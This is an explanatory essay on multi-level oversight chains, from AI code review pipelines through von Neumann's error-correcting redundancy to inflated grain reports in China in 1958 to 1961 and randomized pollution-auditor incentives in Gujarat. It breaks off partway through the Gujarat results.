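# Chains of Checkers: How Errors and Incentives Pass Through Levels of Oversight

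## What a chain of checkers is and how its errors are counted

In a chain of checkers, one person or machine does some work, a second judges whether it is correct, and a third checks the second's judgments. People use these chains when there is more work than one overseer can read, or when the work is too hard for one overseer to follow. For example, a regulator oversees a company's auditor, and a professor re-marks a few of the essays that teaching assistants have marked. The designer of a chain wants to know whether another level will remove errors, pass them along, or add new ones.

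Software companies now run chains like this every day. For example, an AI system writes a change to a program and submits it as a "pull request", a proposal to merge new code into the product. A second AI system reads the proposal and comments on it. An engineer reads the code and the comments and decides whether to merge. At the end of the month, a manager rechecks a few of the engineer's approvals.

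The chain has grown this long because code is now written faster than people can read it. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) writes that reviewers used to keep up because experienced engineers happened to read code faster than their juniors wrote it. An AI agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), gives the same reason for having an AI review AI-written code. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the AI reviewer reads every internal pull request. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find that much of AI's gain in writing code disappears before the software ships, which is consistent with human bottlenecks later in the process.

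Many firms use the full chain, keeping a human level of review above an AI level. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. In it, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still read most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it.

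### Misses and false alarms

Counting errors requires a ground truth, which is the correct answer, known independently of any checker's opinion. A false acceptance, or miss, occurs when a checker passes wrong work. A false rejection, or false alarm, occurs when a checker rejects correct work. The miss rate is the share of faulty work that the checker passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good work that the checker rejects. Because the two rates are shares of different things, adding them gives no useful total. A single "accuracy" figure can also hide a very high rate of either error.

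Raising the bar for an objection usually gives a checker fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI tuned its reviewer to keep false alarms low so that developers would keep trusting it. That choice leads to more misses.

False alarms are also far easier to count than misses, because someone has to deal with each one. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. That suggests false alarms are rare, provided that engineers dispute the findings they disagree with, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. InfoQ (2026) reported that the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic adopted the tool, but that doesn't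 measure misses either. A miss is discovered only when someone later finds the bug and traces it back to the review. In the survey that Kerner describes, only 22% of respondents said their organizations track defects that escape into production, and 24% said theirs track no review metrics at all.

### Four forms of chain

What happens to errors in a chain of checkers depends on what each level looks at. An organization chart doesn't show this, so all chains look alike on it.

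In a relay, each level hears a report from the level below and restates it to the level above. Only the bottom level sees what the report describes. In a chain of gates in series, every checker examines the same piece of work, which goes through only if all of them accept it. In a supervision tree, the bottom level checks the work, the next level checks those checkers, and so on up to a final overseer, who is supposed to keep a large number of people honest with only a few hours of attention. In a ladder, each system that passes inspection inspects the next one. People approve a first AI model, which oversees a stronger second model, which oversees a third. An undetected flaw in one model can therefore affect the inspection of every later model.

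The code example mixes several of these. An engineer who reads the code is a gate, but one who approves it after reading only the AI reviewer's summary is a step in a relay. The manager who samples approvals is the top of a small supervision tree. If she re-reads one approval in twenty, the other nineteen go out as the engineer left them, so nearly all of her effect on quality has to come from the engineer working differently because any approval might be sampled. The AI reviewer may be only an adviser to the one gate, as with Anthropic's tool, whose findings neither approve nor block a change.

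### Relays: how a report decays

Suppose that the truth is a plain yes or no and that each level, independently of the others, flips the report with probability e. Let r be the probability that the report is right when it reaches some level. It can leave that level right in two ways. Either it arrived right and the level copied it faithfully, or it arrived wrong and the level made a second mistake that happened to undo the first:

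new r = (1 − e)·r + e·(1 − r)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives something tidier:

new r − ½ = (1 − 2e)·(r − ½)

So every level shrinks the report's margin over a coin toss by the same factor, 1 − 2e. If the bottom level starts from the truth (r = 1), then after n levels the report is right with probability

(1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2

If each checker is wrong 5% of the time (e = 5%), the final report is right 95% of the time after one level, 79.5% after five, 67.4% after ten and about 56% after twenty.

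The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how errors accumulate in a memory circuit that has to keep re-sending its own signal in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), a set of lectures printed in 1956. He stressed that accumulated error is a problem more because it makes the output irrelevant than because it makes it false. A listener could reverse a report that was reliably false, but the report at the end of a long relay has nothing to do with the question.

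Flips do more harm when they all go in one direction. Suppose each level turns bad news into good 5% of the time and never does the opposite. Good news then always arrives intact, while bad news gets through ten levels with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. The overseer at the top can trust any bad news that arrives, but has less reason to trust good news as levels are added.

Could a sufficiently clever level in the middle repair the damage? Not if the report is all it has. This is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Call the truth X, the report that reaches a level Y, and the report that it sends on Z. If the level learns about X only through Y, then

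I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words: restating a report cannot add information about its source. An editor can make the report shorter or clearer, but can't put back what an earlier level lost. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, compares information to a physical quantity that processes can destroy and never create, and sets out a sharper version with a number in it. A step that flips a yes/no report with probability e passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2e)² of the information that reached it. For e = 5% that is 81% per step, so after ten steps at most 12% of the original information is left.

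The theorem's inequality applies only when the report a level receives is its only link to the truth. It no longer applies once that level examines the source itself, even a small sample of it. Examples include a back-check, in which someone independent repeats part of a checker's work, and an engineer reading the code instead of the summary.

### Gates in series: fewer misses, more good work lost

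When every checker sees the work itself, extra levels help, at least in reducing missed errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, describes each checker, or gate, by the probability that it accepts wrong work and the probability that it accepts right work. If the gates err independently, these probabilities multiply across gates. For example, if three gates each miss 30% of errors, faulty work passes all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

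The same multiplication increases the share of good work that the chain wrongly rejects. If each gate wrongly rejects 5% of good work, a good piece passes all four gates with probability 0.95^4, or 81.5%, so the chain rejects the other 18.5%.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 code changes are faulty, and each gate misses 30% of the faulty changes and rejects 5% of the good ones.

| Gates | Faulty changes accepted | Good changes rejected | Faulty share of what is accepted |
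|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 9 | 88 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 128 | 0.35% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 167 | 0.11% |

The first gate is worth having, since it stops 70 faulty changes and rejects 45 good ones. The fourth stops about two more faulty changes and rejects 39 more good ones, roughly twenty for each fault it catches. Whether the fourth gate is worth having depends on what happens to rejected work. Han points out that when an AI system tries again until something passes, wrongly rejecting an answer wastes time but doesn't affect the quality of the final output. When a rejection is final, as it is for a sound grant application or an honest insurance claim, the fourth gate may well do more harm than good.

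The column of misses is the least reliable because it assumes that the gates err independently. Gates that tend to miss the same faults let through many more faults than that assumption predicts. In Han's worked example, three gates with a 30% average miss rate and moderately correlated errors let through about 9.5% of faults, whereas the formula for independent errors gives 2.7%.

### Von Neumann's remedy

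A computer of von Neumann's day contained thousands of vacuum tubes, each of which could misfire. A calculation passed through long sequences of them, so the relay formula predicted useless results. Von Neumann proposed adding redundancy at every stage by building three copies of each part, giving them the same input, and passing the majority output to the next stage.

For three copies that each err with probability e, independently, the vote goes wrong when exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or when all three are, which has probability e³. The sum is

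3e² − 2e³

When each of the three parts fails 5% of the time (e = 5%), the vote fails about 0.7% of the time. The vote fails less often than a single part whenever e is below one half.

Three checkers should work as a series of gates if their main fault is misses, and as a voting panel if it is false rejections. With the rates from the table, three gates cut misses from 30% to 2.7%, while a vote cuts them only to 21.6%. But the gates raise false rejections from 5% to 14%, while the vote lowers them to 0.7%.

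So far the vote itself has been perfect. Somebody or something has to count it, though, and von Neumann let that component fail too. If the vote-counter errs with probability v, the output is wrong with probability

v + (1 − 2v)(3e² − 2e³)

If both are 5%, the result is 5.7%, slightly worse than a single copy with no vote. The whole can't be more reliable than its last component, because that component produces the output.

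When the vote is repeated at every stage with components that err 5% of the time, the error rate settles at about 5.9%, however long the chain, because each vote corrects errors from the previous stage before they accumulate. By contrast, the plain relay is already wrong 33% of the time after ten levels.

Von Neumann showed that this works only if the vote-counter errs less than one time in six. At or above that rate, voting doesn't improve matters at any error level, and repeated voting drifts to a coin toss, as the relay does. His construction for arbitrary circuits, in which many components combine different signals and can't simply vote on copies of one, needed an error rate below 0.73% per component. Larger panels tolerate worse vote-counters. Sun extends the calculation to any odd number of votes, and by his formula the limit is about 23% for five votes and rises slowly toward 50% as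 the panel grows.

Voting takes a very large number of parts because the votes need independent inputs, and three voters that read the same three reports share whatever errors those reports contain. Each voter therefore needs three sources of its own, each of those needs three more, and the number of parts roughly triples with every stage. For a calculation 160 steps deep, von Neumann got about 2 × 10^76 components, somewhat more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe. He then proposed a scheme with fewer parts, which carries each signal on a large bundle of wires and shuffles the wires between stages to keep their errors from clustering. It needed bundles of about 20,000 wires. The overhead per original part grows slowly with the size of the machine. According to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023), a reliable version of a circuit of N parts needs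 on the order of N log N parts. Von Neumann seems to have been unhappy with both schemes, judging by the neurophysiologist McCulloch's recollection in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, because the mathematics required better neurons than he could expect to find in a real brain.

Applying the remedy for tubes to checkers requires some generous assumptions. The copies must all face the same question with the same right answer, they must err independently, and each must have a fixed error rate, whatever the input and whatever happened before. Von Neumann called this last assumption unrealistic even for his own components, whose error rates might vary with the input and change with age. Human and AI checkers surely violate it more badly, since a subtle bug is hard for everybody on the panel.

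### The checker's own choice

Unlike a tube, an engineer also decides how hard to look, and the formulas above don't account for this. Reading a change properly might take an hour and skimming it five minutes, and on most days both lead to the same approval. So e is partly a choice, and it depends on what the checker gains by being careful and loses by being careless.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers are choosing to skim. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that nobody can read all the new code line by line and still do the rest of the job. Gill's firm sells a product for this problem and sponsored the survey, so some caution is warranted. Still, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-written code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Trębacz lists over-reliance by developers among the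 new risks of OpenAI's own AI reviewer.

That risk can cancel the benefit of adding a gate, even if no one breaks a rule. Suppose an engineer working alone misses 30% of faults, and the firm adds an AI reviewer that can block a change and also misses 30%, independently. If the engineer reads as carefully as before, the pair misses 9%. If the engineer relaxes and now misses 60%, the pair misses 18%. If the engineer starts approving whatever the AI passes, the pair misses 30%, the same as the engineer did alone, although the firm now pays for two levels of checking.

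Better work from the level below also doesn't solve the problem by itself. When faults are rare, careful checking mostly finds nothing, so a checker rewarded only for finding faults will stop looking once the error rate falls below some break-even point. The checker then needs another incentive, such as a wage that depends on back-checks or a penalty for misses that are discovered.

CodeRabbit has a rule of this sort, as Gill described it to Kerner. The firm tracks the defects that each engineer introduces, and an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review has to send later changes through a human reviewer until the record improves. The rule penalizes only the engineer who submits the code, so a reviewer in such a firm can skim changes at very little personal risk. Similarly, when survey respondents were asked who answers for a change that one AI agent wrote, another reviewed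 and an automated system merged, 48% named the person who requested it and 14% the person who approved it.

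## Grain reports passed upward in China, 1958 to 1961

A report passed through several levels loses information even when every level tries to copy it faithfully. In China in the late 1950s, every level also had a reason to inflate the grain figures. Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialize the country quickly. The campaign put farmers into large collective farms, called communes, and moved tens of millions of them into ironmaking, irrigation works and the cities. Grain output fell steeply in 1959 and 1960, while reports reaching Beijing described a large surplus. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from 16.5 to 45 million (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*).

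### How the figures traveled

Communes reported their harvests to the county, counties to the province, and provinces to the central government. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) explains that Beijing had almost no other way to learn how large the harvests were. The state had closed the private grain markets, so no market price could rise when food ran short. Newspapers reported record yields, and local officials staged what leaders saw when they toured the countryside. The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices and took its numbers from local bureaus, which answered to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised the provincial bureaus to report whatever pleased those leaders and to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them.

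Officials could see what high and low figures did for a career. Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast for the Leap, rose to the Politburo, the party's top committee. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, lost his post. In 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a long letter criticizing the Leap and the false yields, and Mao purged him. (Even that letter didn't mention famine.)

Ambition seems to have mattered as well as fear. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who had more to gain from a promotion. The alternates' provinces had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher and about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people.

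A high figure also did harm, but mostly to the villages. Until 1957 the state set the grain levy on each piece of land according to past yields. From 1958 it used an estimate of the coming harvest, so an inflated estimate led directly to a larger levy.

As a result, local officials competed to report the highest yields. On June 8, 1958, officials of a commune in Henan announced a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 metric tons per hectare. The reported record rose to 2,394 jin three days later, 5,103 by the end of June, and 8,585 in September. The rice record rose from 3,275 jin in July to 60,437 in September, or about 450 tons per hectare. People called these announcements "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

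### Reported and corrected harvests

After the famine, statisticians recalculated the harvests. Fan and colleagues set the corrected 1958 figures for 22 provinces beside the ones that the provinces had sent to Beijing. All 22 had overstated their output. A selection, in millions of tons, with totals added up from their figures:

| Province | Reported | Corrected | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
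| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Hebei | 22.5 | 8.4 | 169% |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154% |
| Hubei | 22.5 | 9.9 | 128% |
| Jiangsu | 22.5 | 11.1 | 103% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |
| All 22 provinces | 417 | 186 | 125% |

Nobody in the chain had to invent a doubling. If communes, counties and provinces had each added 31% to what they heard, 186 million tons would have become 417 million. (The figures don't show how the exaggeration really divided among the levels.)

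The leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were inflated, but they discounted them far too little. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for exaggeration and told Mao that the national harvest was 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. The leaders planned for a surplus. Mao proposed planting less grain to rest the soil, and the area sown fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tons in 1959, a record for the decade, even though output fell by 15% that year.

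### Two years without relief

Fan and colleagues couldn't directly observe what each level of government knew, or when, so they inferred it from where the grain went. The central government decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remaining procured grain to sell back to villages that had run short. Officials who knew about a famine and wanted to relieve it would have moved the grain they controlled toward the hungry.

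They used yearly data on China's provinces from 1954 to 1966 to estimate how strongly each flow of grain responded to the severity of the famine each year. The estimates allow for fixed differences between provinces, nationwide changes from year to year, population, urbanization, procurement and rainfall. They tried four measures of severity: the fall in the corrected harvest, official death rates, the number of people in the 1990 census born in each year, and child deaths that women recalled in a 1988 survey. With the first measure, the responses per 100 tons of lost harvest were as follows.

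| Year | Grain sent out of the province (tons) | Grain sold back to its villages (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 (floods) | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 (floods) | −29 | +26 |
| 1959 | +4, not distinguishable from zero | +15 |
| 1960 | −4, not distinguishable from zero | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

In the flood years Beijing took much less grain from provinces that had lost their crops. It did not do this in 1959 and 1960. Provincial officials were already sending extra grain to the worst-hit villages, some of it from state granaries and without telling Beijing, but Beijing provided no relief until 1961. By the paper's estimates, the famine killed about 4.1 million people in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. State granaries held 16.5 million tons of grain in 1960.

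That is good evidence of what Beijing did but weaker evidence of what it knew. To infer what the leaders knew, Fan and colleagues have to assume that they would have sent relief if they had known about the famine. They argue for this mainly on political grounds: peasants were the party's base, and Mao did reverse course in the end. But the grain rules may also explain the missing response. The same reform that gave provinces control over sell-back grain based their net deliveries to the center on 1957 levels, which may have kept transfers from adjusting. The 1959 result is also ambiguous when the paper measures severity by deaths. Provinces with more deaths sent out more grain that year, but sending out the grain may have caused the deaths. The harvest measure is less open to this objection.

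In 1959 a few local officials did report shortages. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they reported that the problem was under control, although it had become worse. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders hid the disaster and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao heard about it in October 1960. He then sent colleagues to investigate and asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months around his home town in Hunan in early 1961 and came back convinced of the disaster. All of these people bypassed the reporting chain and looked at local conditions themselves, and the back-checks in the next case use the same idea.

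### How much did false reports explain?

Meng and colleagues explain the famine without assuming that anyone lied. They estimate that China produced 2,421 calories of grain per person per day in 1959, about three times the 804 people needed to stay alive. Even after the state took its share, the countryside as a whole kept 2,329 per person. There was enough food on average, so they have to explain why some rural areas had so little. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the regions that grew more grain per person.

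A 2010 version of *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* attributes the famine to regional quotas that the state set in advance, from past production, and couldn't easily change when the harvest failed. It gives an example in which everyone tells the truth. Two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of grain to survive. Region A grows 225 tons in a normal year and region B grows 150, but one year in five, both harvests are 20% smaller. A well-meaning planner who wants everyone to have 120 tons on average fixes the quotas at 96 tons from A and 24 from B, and sends the total to the city. In a bad year A harvests 180 tons and keeps 84, while B harvests 120 and keeps 96. Both have too little to survive, and the shortage is worse in A, which has the better farmland, while the city still receives 120 tons.

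In the 2015 paper, this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the famine's deaths. That leaves more than half for other causes, including false reports, the diversion of farm labor, waste in communal kitchens and political zeal. Kung and Chen attribute about 17% of the excess death rate to the political rank of provincial leaders. These percentages can't be added together, because both may include the effects of an ambitious governor accepting a high quota.

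Fan and colleagues answer that the system wasn't always so rigid. From 1954 to 1957, procurement moved by about 25 tons for every 100-ton change in a province's output. This relationship disappeared in 1959 and 1960 and returned in 1961. They infer that quotas adjusted whenever Beijing had accurate information. The argument is reasonable, though the 1958 changes in the procurement rules make the years before and after harder to compare.

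The two accounts also overlap more than the dispute suggests. One reason the 2010 paper gives for fixed quotas is that neither peasants nor local leaders had an incentive to report the harvest truthfully. On that view, Beijing based quotas on past production partly because it couldn't trust the reports. False reporting might then have done some of its damage even if no one believed the reports.

The historian Frank Dikötter disagrees about Mao's part in this. In the International Herald Tribune article *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (2010), based on party archives, he writes that Mao received many reports about conditions in the countryside, knew about the horror and pushed for more grain anyway. At a secret meeting in March 1959, Mao ordered the party to procure up to a third of all the grain. If Dikötter is right, false reports explain little of the delay, because enough true ones reached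 Mao and he chose not to act on them.

The March 1959 order doesn't settle what Mao knew. Taking a third of the harvest was brutal if the harvest was 200 million tons. But if Mao believed Tan's worst case of 375 million, he would have expected 250 million tons to remain, more than the whole country had actually grown. The decision to plant less grain is also hard to explain if he already knew that food was scarce. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation by 1960. Meng and colleagues date the government's first systematic response to that summer, when it began returning workers to their villages and cutting urban rations. According to Fan and colleagues, the Xinyang news didn't reach Mao until months later.

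The case for blaming false reporting is strongest for the decisions of 1958 and 1959: the exports, the smaller sown area and the size of the quotas. Its role in the failure to send relief in 1960 is much more contested. Fan and colleagues don't estimate what share of the deaths false reporting caused.

### When an interested report loses its content

Even if the minister in Beijing had been perfectly level-headed and had known exactly how much his officials liked to exaggerate, he could in general have recovered only part of the truth from their reports. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed this in *Strategic Information Transmission*, and their model is the starting point for the study of "cheap talk", meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't verify.

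In the standard example, the harvest x is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the official knows x. After hearing the official's report, the minister chooses an action a. He wants a to equal x, so his loss is (a − x)². The official wants the minister to act as if the harvest were larger by an amount b, so the official's loss is (a − x − b)².

Exact reporting can't last. If the minister believed every number, an official with a harvest of 0.40 and b = 0.05 would report 0.45. If the minister then subtracted 0.05 from every report, the official would report 0.50, and so on. Reporting can last if it is vaguer, so that the official in effect reveals only which of several ranges the harvest falls in and the minister acts on the midpoint of that range. If the ranges are wide enough, claiming the next one up would push the minister further than the official wants, so the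 official has no reason to lie about the range.

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give a short derivation of how many ranges are possible. An official whose harvest sits exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other. The official's ideal action, x + b, therefore lies halfway between the minister's two actions. It follows that each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length L and there are N ranges, the lengths add up to

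N·L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since L has to be positive, N ranges are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

For b = 0.05, at most three ranges are possible, since three give 0.6 and four give 1.2, which is over the limit. The three ranges run from 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. The lowest is the narrowest, so an admission of disaster is fairly precise, while a report of a good harvest covers more than half of the possibilities. This makes sense because an official who wants to look good has little reason to fake a disaster.

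The following table uses Jain and Roy's formula for the minister's average squared error and compares it with the error he would make if he heard nothing.

| Preference gap b | Distinguishable reports | Reduction in the minister's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

When only one report is possible, the official says the same thing whatever the harvest, and the minister learns nothing. These are also best cases. It is always possible for the official to babble and the minister to ignore it, even when both would be better off talking. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's original proof and repaired it. The theorem itself is correct.)

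In 1958, Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu all reported grain harvests of exactly 22.5 million tons, or 45 billion jin, though their real harvests ranged from 8.4 to 11.1 million. Hunan and Sichuan both reported exactly twice that. A minister could have learned little from these reports beyond which provinces were big and which were middling, which he already knew. Correcting for the average exaggeration wouldn't have given him accurate provincial figures either. Dividing every report by 2.25 makes the total for the 22 provinces come out right, but it gives Shandong 22 million tons instead of 12 million, and Jilin 2.7 million instead of 5.3 million.

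The model fits badly in one respect. Its minister is right on average, because he knows b and corrects for it, but Tan's estimate was more than double the truth. Fan and colleagues find the same problem in a related theory, Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes men", in which subordinates echo the boss's opinion and a rational boss allows for that. They suggest that Mao didn't allow for it enough because he wanted the Leap to be working. Cheap talk can explain why the reports carried so little information, but wishful thinking is probably needed too to explain the size of the error.

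### Passing the report through intermediaries

The harvest reports passed through several people, each with their own interests. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends the model to chains of this kind. In equilibria where nobody randomizes, intermediaries can never improve on direct communication between the official and the minister, and their order makes no difference. Making any one of them more biased can reduce but never increase the information that reaches the minister.

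An intermediary passes a message on faithfully only if the honest version leads to an action the intermediary likes at least as much as the action any other available message would produce. In the three-report example with b = 0.05, the minister's actions are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A provincial governor who hears "lowest range" expects a harvest of 0.07. If the governor's own preference gap is 0.15, the governor's ideal action is 0.22, which is closer to 0.30 than to 0.07, so the governor upgrades the report to "middle range". The minister anticipates this, and the three-report arrangement fails, though two reports would still work. For all three to work, the governor's gap has to be below about 0.12.

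This differs from the relay formula, in which every extra level does damage. Ten officials in a row, each with a gap of 0.05, can deliver the same three reports as one official, because none of them gains by changing what they heard. But a single badly biased governor can stop any information from getting through. Real hierarchies presumably have both problems, since officials make honest mistakes and also distort reports for their own benefit.

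Intermediaries can help once they may randomize. *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) gives a formula for such cases. In one example, the official has a gap of 0.3, which makes him too biased to tell the minister anything directly, and the intermediary has a gap of −0.1, so he leans slightly toward low figures. The official tells the intermediary "low" if the harvest is below 0.2 and "high" otherwise. The intermediary always passes on "low", but changes "high" to "low" three times in eight. The minister knows this, so he responds to "low" with 0.4 and to "high" with 0.6.

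Without added noise, the minister would take "low" to mean a harvest of about 0.1 and act on that, so an official with a gap of 0.3 would never admit to a bad year. Noise helps because the intermediary's false "lows" make the word weaker evidence of a bad harvest, so the official becomes willing to use it. This reduces the minister's average squared error by only 12% compared with hearing nothing.

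*A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction* (Mechtenberg and Münster, 2011) shows that an intermediary can improve communication, even one who leans the same way as the official. It is less clear whether people actually behave this way. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) describes an experiment in which a noisy intermediary made senders more truthful, but the noise could destroy more information than the extra honesty added. In a later experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim, mediation left the receiver better off.

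Changing the shape of the chain can help more than adding noise. The appendix gives an example in which an official has a gap of 0.1 and two intermediaries each have a gap of 0.8. The official could send two distinct reports if he spoke to the minister directly. He could not do so through either intermediary alone, because someone so biased always prefers to say "high". But if the official tells both intermediaries at once and each reports separately to the minister, either of the official's two reports can get through intact. The minister treats any disagreement between the intermediaries as a sign of total crop failure, which is what they least want him to believe, so neither dares to exaggerate alone.

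It works only if the two don't agree to exaggerate together, which would benefit them both. It also needs a second channel that the first one doesn't control. China's local statistical bureaus were nominally such a channel, but their staff took orders from the same leaders whose harvests they were counting.

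## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and who pays them

An outside auditor can give a regulator the second channel that Beijing lacked. The auditor inspects a factory and reports on it without taking orders from its owner. But in most audit markets the owner chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their study is probably the best direct test of how incentives affect a checker's accuracy, because they assigned the incentives at random and compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

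### An audit that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat has about 5% of India's people and 19% of its registered manufacturing output. In 1995 farmers sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a research funder that supported the later experiment. The state's High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had some 20,000 plants to regulate, would continue its own inspections.

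An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

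But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, or roughly $480 at the time, and some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as 10,000 rupees. At the board's official rates, a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At such low prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

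The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to end the scheme because the board did nothing with the reports. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a 2016 Harvard Kennedy School teaching case.

### Readings just below the limit

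The legal limit for suspended particles in boiler exhaust was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% were above it.

This pattern could have an innocent explanation: plants might clean their exhaust just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. To test these explanations, the researchers hired engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. In these back-checks, only 19% of the particle readings fell just below the limit, and 59% exceeded it.

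The engineers also found more very clean exhaust than the auditors had reported. Auditors had no obvious reason to make clean clients look worse, but Duflo and colleagues suggest that making up a reading just under the limit was cheaper than taking one. If so, many audits contained no measurement to correct, and a fixed correction would have worked no better than it would have for China's grain reports.

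Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings were within the legal limits, compared with about 84% of the auditors' readings. If auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal, they missed about 65% of the violations.

### The four changes

With the board's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 plants to follow new audit rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules differed from the old ones in four ways.

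The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about the 20% chance but weren't warned of particular visits. In the first year, the rules specified no penalty for a bad result.

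In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. To measure accuracy, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, divided by the standard deviation of the back-check readings (how widely those readings vary), and averaged the results across pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

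Averaging helps because a plant's real emissions can change between two visits, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of misreporting. Over many readings, random differences tend to cancel out, leaving any consistent underreporting visible in the average.

Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees, back-checks and random assignment depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more can still invent numbers. Back-checks alone are a weak incentive if plants still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency still brings in work. An auditor assigned at random will still skip the sampling if the fee doesn't cover it.

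### More honest reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the engineers rechecked plants in both groups. The table compares the auditors' readings with the engineers' readings for all pollutants together. The figures for the new rules combine the old-system figures with the estimated effects of the reform.

| Auditors' readings compared with back-checks | Old rules | New rules |
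|---|---|---|
| Extra readings within the legal limit | 29 percentage points | 5 points |
| Extra readings just below the limit | 27 points | 8.5 points |
| Average reading, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too low |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. By the same rough calculation, auditors under the new rules missed about 14% of violations instead of 65%. Some false reporting remained. For suspended particles, 39% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. The table leaves out the plants that filed no audit, roughly 30% of each group in a typical year.

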